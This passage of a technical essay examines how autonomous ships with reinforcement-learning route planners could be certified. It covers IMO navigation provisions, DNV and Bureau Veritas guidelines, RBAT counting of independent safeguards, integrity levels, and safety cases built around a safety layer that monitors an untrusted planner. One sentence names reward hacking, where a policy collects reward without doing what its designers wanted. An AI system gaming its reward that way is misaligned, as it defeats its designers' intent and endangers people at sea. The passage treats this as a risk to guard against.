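Under Chapter 16, on navigation, the master, who may be ashore, should approve every change to the voyage plan and verify that it is correct. No master can do that for a planner that revises its route every few seconds. However, the chapter allows the ship to deviate from its planned route within predefined limits. A designer could therefore define a corridor in which the planner may manoeuvre freely, and have the ship alert the master when it needs to leave that corridor. A wide corridor gives the planner more room to avoid traffic but leaves more of the navigation to software that the master has not checked.

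Under two further provisions on collision avoidance, evasive action should be based on a risk assessment and should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. A policy network outputs a command without explicitly assessing the risk, so an online risk model may be the simplest way to provide that assessment. The second provision would rule out the late correction in the narrow-channel encounter, where the safety layer steered the ship away from the shoal and closer to the ferry.

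### What classification societies ask for

Flag states rely on classification societies for much of the technical work. One of these, DNV, acts as a third-party verifier. Its guideline for autonomous ships, DNV-CG-0264, builds on the same IMO circular that flag states used before the code. The guideline has one process for new concepts that challenge the rules on minimum crew, and another for developers who want DNV to verify what their technology can do.

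In January 2025 DNV added the AROS class notations, for "autonomous and remotely operated ships". A class notation is a label on a ship's class certificate that shows which extra standards the ship meets. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes the AROS notations as combining the guideline's risk-based process with a set of functional requirements, such as being able to respond to abnormal events. The notations distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. DNV can also evaluate the safety of a pilot phase separately, because some developers don't know exactly what they will build until they have tried it.

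None of this is specific to learned software. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from Bureau Veritas, another classification society, is more specific. It calls for documentation of the training data, the model, the risks and the people responsible. For reinforcement learning, it adds circuit breakers and protection against reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. It also lists events that may require a new risk assessment, including a new operating environment and a significant drop in performance.

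The guidelines include a worked example of a machine learning system for autonomous navigation. The system operates only when visibility is above 2 nautical miles, its sensors provide at least 90% data coverage, and the model's performance is "within acceptable thresholds". The last condition is hard to apply at sea because nobody can measure a planner's collision rate from hour to hour. The number of corrections by the safety layer is probably the best substitute. The example also treats operation without human supervision as a foreseeable misuse, so it offers little guidance for an uncrewed ship that nobody is supervising.

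More importantly, the guidelines exclude the integration of machine learning into larger systems. An applicant could use them to document the planner but would need another source for the argument that the planner, risk model, safety layer and fallback controller are safe together. Bureau Veritas applies the term "operational envelope" to the machine learning system, whereas the IMO applies it to the whole ship, so an applicant cannot copy the definition from one set of documents into the other.

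### Counting independent layers with RBAT

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) gives flag states a common way to judge how many layers a ship needs. DNV developed it for EMSA, and the IMO's code lists it among possible methods, alongside STPA. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem et al., 2024) sets out 19 steps. The analyst lists the ship's control actions, asks how each could become unsafe, and rates each resulting scenario by how often the ship meets conditions in which the scenario could cause an accident, how severe the worst outcome would be, and how effective the mitigations are.

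The last rating depends on the number of independent measures against the failure. Fault handling built into the failing component is rated "moderate" at most, because one software error can both cause the failure and disable the response. One independent measure raises the rating to "medium", two to "high" and three to "very high". A measure counts only if it would work in that scenario, is reliably available, survives the event, and is independent of both the original failure and the other measures. The analyst may not count more measures than there are independent ways of detecting the danger.

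Suppose a learned planner steers towards the ferry in the narrow channel, and the route check, risk model and safety layer could each prevent the collision. Under this RBAT rule, at most one of them would count as a measure, because all three find the ferry in the same track list. If the planner made its mistake because the ferry was missing from that list, none of them would count. An operator watching the ship's cameras would count, and an alarm that uses raw radar data might.

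An operator counts as a safeguard only if they are watching. Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish active supervision, in which a person follows the ship continuously, from passive supervision, in which a person waits for an alarm. Switching to passive supervision can lower the rating by one level in many scenarios, because some software errors raise no alarm. If one operator supervises two ships that enter port at the same time, measures that need the operator's full attention may not count for either ship.

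A less severe accident sometimes needs more attention than the worst one. A speed limit can make a collision with another ship survivable, but a kayaker may die even at low speed, and radar may not detect the kayak. An analysis that considered only collisions between ships could therefore miss the larger remaining risk.

RBAT counts measures regardless of how often each one fails, so a proven safety layer and a simple alarm may earn the same credit. Kvinnesland and colleagues allow exceptions if the applicant can justify them. For example, an emergency stop that meets a demanding machinery standard can count for two levels.

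### Do integrity levels suit a neural network?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, sets numerical targets called safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function is needed no more than once a year, it may fail at most one time in 10 at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2 and one in 1,000 at SIL 3. For functions needed more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

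These numbers make sense for a relay or a circuit board, which wears out at random. A trained network, which doesn't wear out, fails whenever it receives an input it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. The same network could have a low rate in open water and a high one in a harbour.

For ordinary software, the standard relies on a disciplined development process, which includes checking that the tests have run every part of the code. That check means little for a neural network, because the behaviour that matters depends on its weights. The code is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single input runs nearly all of it.

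Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, agree that IEC 61508 does not fully address machine learning, but they would extend it. They use the standard to set the safety target and a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), to decide what evidence a learned component needs. The report defines three classes of AI technology. Existing standards are sufficient for Class 1, such as a fixed set of rules, while Class 2 needs additional methods. For Class 3, no known methods can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

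Barker and colleagues place a reinforcement learning controller in Class 3 if it keeps learning at sea and works without other safeguards. They suggest not using such a controller alone for any safety function. A designer can move it to a lower class by preventing it from learning at sea, having simpler components check its decisions, and adding a fallback. A frozen planner with the layers described in earlier sections would probably belong in Class 2.

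This is a reasonable way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't turn test results into a SIL. Barker and colleagues work through only one property of a camera-based recognition system, namely whether its designers can specify the data it needs. The methods are also still changing. ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed series, TS 22440, and the vote on a draft of its third part closed in April 2026. For now, it makes more sense to assign a SIL to the safety layer, the supervisor and the computers they run on than to the planner.

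### A short safety case

A safety case combines these pieces into one argument. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has published two methods for building one. SACE covers the whole autonomous system, including what happens when parts fail or the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. AMLAS covers a single machine learning component, from its safety requirements through its data, training and verification to its deployment. York's researchers wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers. For a planner trained by reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward replace labelled data and need the same scrutiny. Barker and colleagues say that AMLAS isn't yet suited to the highest integrity levels and that it focuses on failures specific to machine learning.

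The top claim in the safety case for a ship in a narrow channel might be that, within its operational envelope, the ship has no more fatal collisions and groundings than conventional ships on the same route. The envelope could limit the ship to that channel and its approaches, with a top speed of 10 knots, visibility above 2 nautical miles and no more than four ships within 6 miles. The learned planner's operational design domain could be narrower and exclude tugs with tows. When a tow appears, the ship switches to a conventional planner and continues within its operational envelope.

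| Component | Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | Within its ODD, gives a command that would cause a fatal accident at most once in 5,000 hours | Simulations with the layers off; searches for failures; shadow mode at sea | Encounters missing from training and tests |
| Online risk model | Rejects routes that are dangerous but break no single limit | Comparison with expert judgments and records of near misses | An uncalibrated index and limit |
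| Safety layer | Fails to prevent an accident in at most 1 in 1,000 such cases | Proof; measured turning and stopping distances; fault injection | Target ships that turn unexpectedly; strong current |
| Fallback controller | Takes over in time and brings the ship to a state it can maintain | Calculated switching distances; failures triggered in sea trials | A channel with no room to stop or turn |
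| Shared track list | Almost never omits a ship on a collision course | Recorded sensor data checked by people; comparison with a separate radar channel | Small boats in fog; radar echoes that merge with the shore |

A planner that gives one dangerous command in 5,000 hours and a safety layer that fails to stop one in 1,000 of them would together just meet the invented benchmark of one fatal accident in 5 million hours, without other safeguards. Splitting the claim also makes testing feasible. Engineers could support the planner's figure with 15,000 hours free of dangerous commands, which three ships in shadow mode could collect in a year. They could support the layer's figure with about 3,000 dangerous situations in a simulator without a failure.

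The table has no numbers for the risk model or the fallback controller. Without calibration, nobody knows how many dangerous routes the risk model would catch, so it is safer to treat any protection it adds as a bonus. The fallback controller takes over when the planner or the safety layer stops working, and whether it can keep the ship safe depends on the geography at each point of the route.

The track list is the weakest part of the safety argument because all the other claims depend on it. If it omitted a ship on a collision course once in 50,000 hours and the other crew did nothing, the autonomous ship would have a collision every ten years, however good its other components were. If each collision were fatal, that would be 100 times as often as the benchmark allows. An applicant who can fund only one improvement should probably add a second way of detecting ships.

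### Can the safety layer carry the whole claim?

Some engineers would leave the planner out of the safety argument. They reason that if a verified layer blocks every dangerous command, it doesn't matter how the planner works. This is the idea behind Simplex, and it would let engineers retrain the planner without redoing the layer's proof. The ISO/IEC report also covers using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment.

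Emergency shutdown systems in the process industry are a strong precedent. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe how these systems use their own sensors to monitor the process and shut it down if a value passes its limit. Such a system can be far simpler than the controller it guards, and it works regardless of why the controller failed.

Unlike a chemical plant, a ship usually has a safety layer that shares the planner's tracks, and it often has no equivalent of shutdown. Kvinnesland and colleagues note that a supervisor could cut power to the thrusters independently of the failed software, but whether that is safe depends on what the ship is doing. They also warn that a supervisor may have to be as advanced as the component it supervises, and work on a different principle, to catch every output that looks normal but is wrong. Such a safety layer would no longer be simple and would be much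 harder to verify.

The other objection is that the accident rate depends on how often the layer has to act. If the layer fails one time in 1,000 and has to prevent an accident once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If it has to prevent an accident ten times a day, the ship will have three or four accidents a year. One of the planners by Vaaler and colleagues depended almost completely on its filter, and a safety case that ignored the planner would treat that one the same as the others.

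No one has shown that a safety layer for ships can keep failures to one in 1,000. In the simulated Trondheim crossings, the filter prevented every collision, but probably only about 17 of the 100 episodes needed it. Zero failures in 17 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of 16%.

A safety layer may leave the collision rules to the planner, as the filter by Zhang and colleagues largely did. An action mask can enforce formal versions of the rules, but the proof by Krasowski and Althoff covers only two ships on the open sea.

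On balance, the planner needs its own assurance, but much less than it would need without the layer. The applicant has to show that the planner rarely depends on the layer and follows the traffic rules wherever no mask enforces them, and then keep measuring both in service. The applicant does not have to prove that the network is safe in every situation. If corrections become more frequent than the safety case assumes, the safety case no longer holds, and the ship should stop using the planner even if it has not had an accident.

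A fully untrusted planner could still be acceptable in a narrow setting, such as a small, slow boat on a sheltered lake. The boat can stop almost anywhere, and its safety layer could use separate range sensors. These same two conditions make emergency shutdown systems work.

### Approved and proposed ships

The IMO says the number of crewless and remotely operated ships is limited, though a growing number have completed successful trials. DNV names the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, Reach Remote and Ocean Infinity as flagship projects it has been involved in, but does not describe how any of them plans its route, so their existence is not evidence for learned planners. An AROS notation would not be such evidence either, because a ship can earn one for remote control, with a person ashore making every decision.

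The IMO's code excludes warships, so naval vessels are following a separate path. Naval News' *DNV and Fassmer to Cooperate on Autonomous Naval Vessels* (2026) reports that DNV and the German shipbuilder Fassmer have agreed to develop and classify autonomous vessels for navies and governments, using DNV's guidelines and the AROS notations. No vessel has yet gained approval through this agreement.

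No cargo ship appears to have an approval that depends on a learned planner. The closest precedent at sea is the *Sim2Sea* trial by Cui and colleagues, which used virtual coastlines and had a qualified operator on board. These conditions resembled those of a provisional certificate, but the 17-ton vessel was much smaller than a typical cargo ship. milliAmpere 2 carried members of the public, but its planner was not learned.

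A conditionally unmanned bridge would be a more gradual way to introduce a learned planner. The officer on watch could leave the bridge in open water, good visibility and light traffic, and an alarm would call them back when conditions changed. Because the master and crew would still be on board, the ship would be easier to compare with a conventional one than an uncrewed vessel would be. But the officer might need several minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation. The safety case would have to show that the planner, the safety layer and the fallback controller can keep the ship safe for that long.
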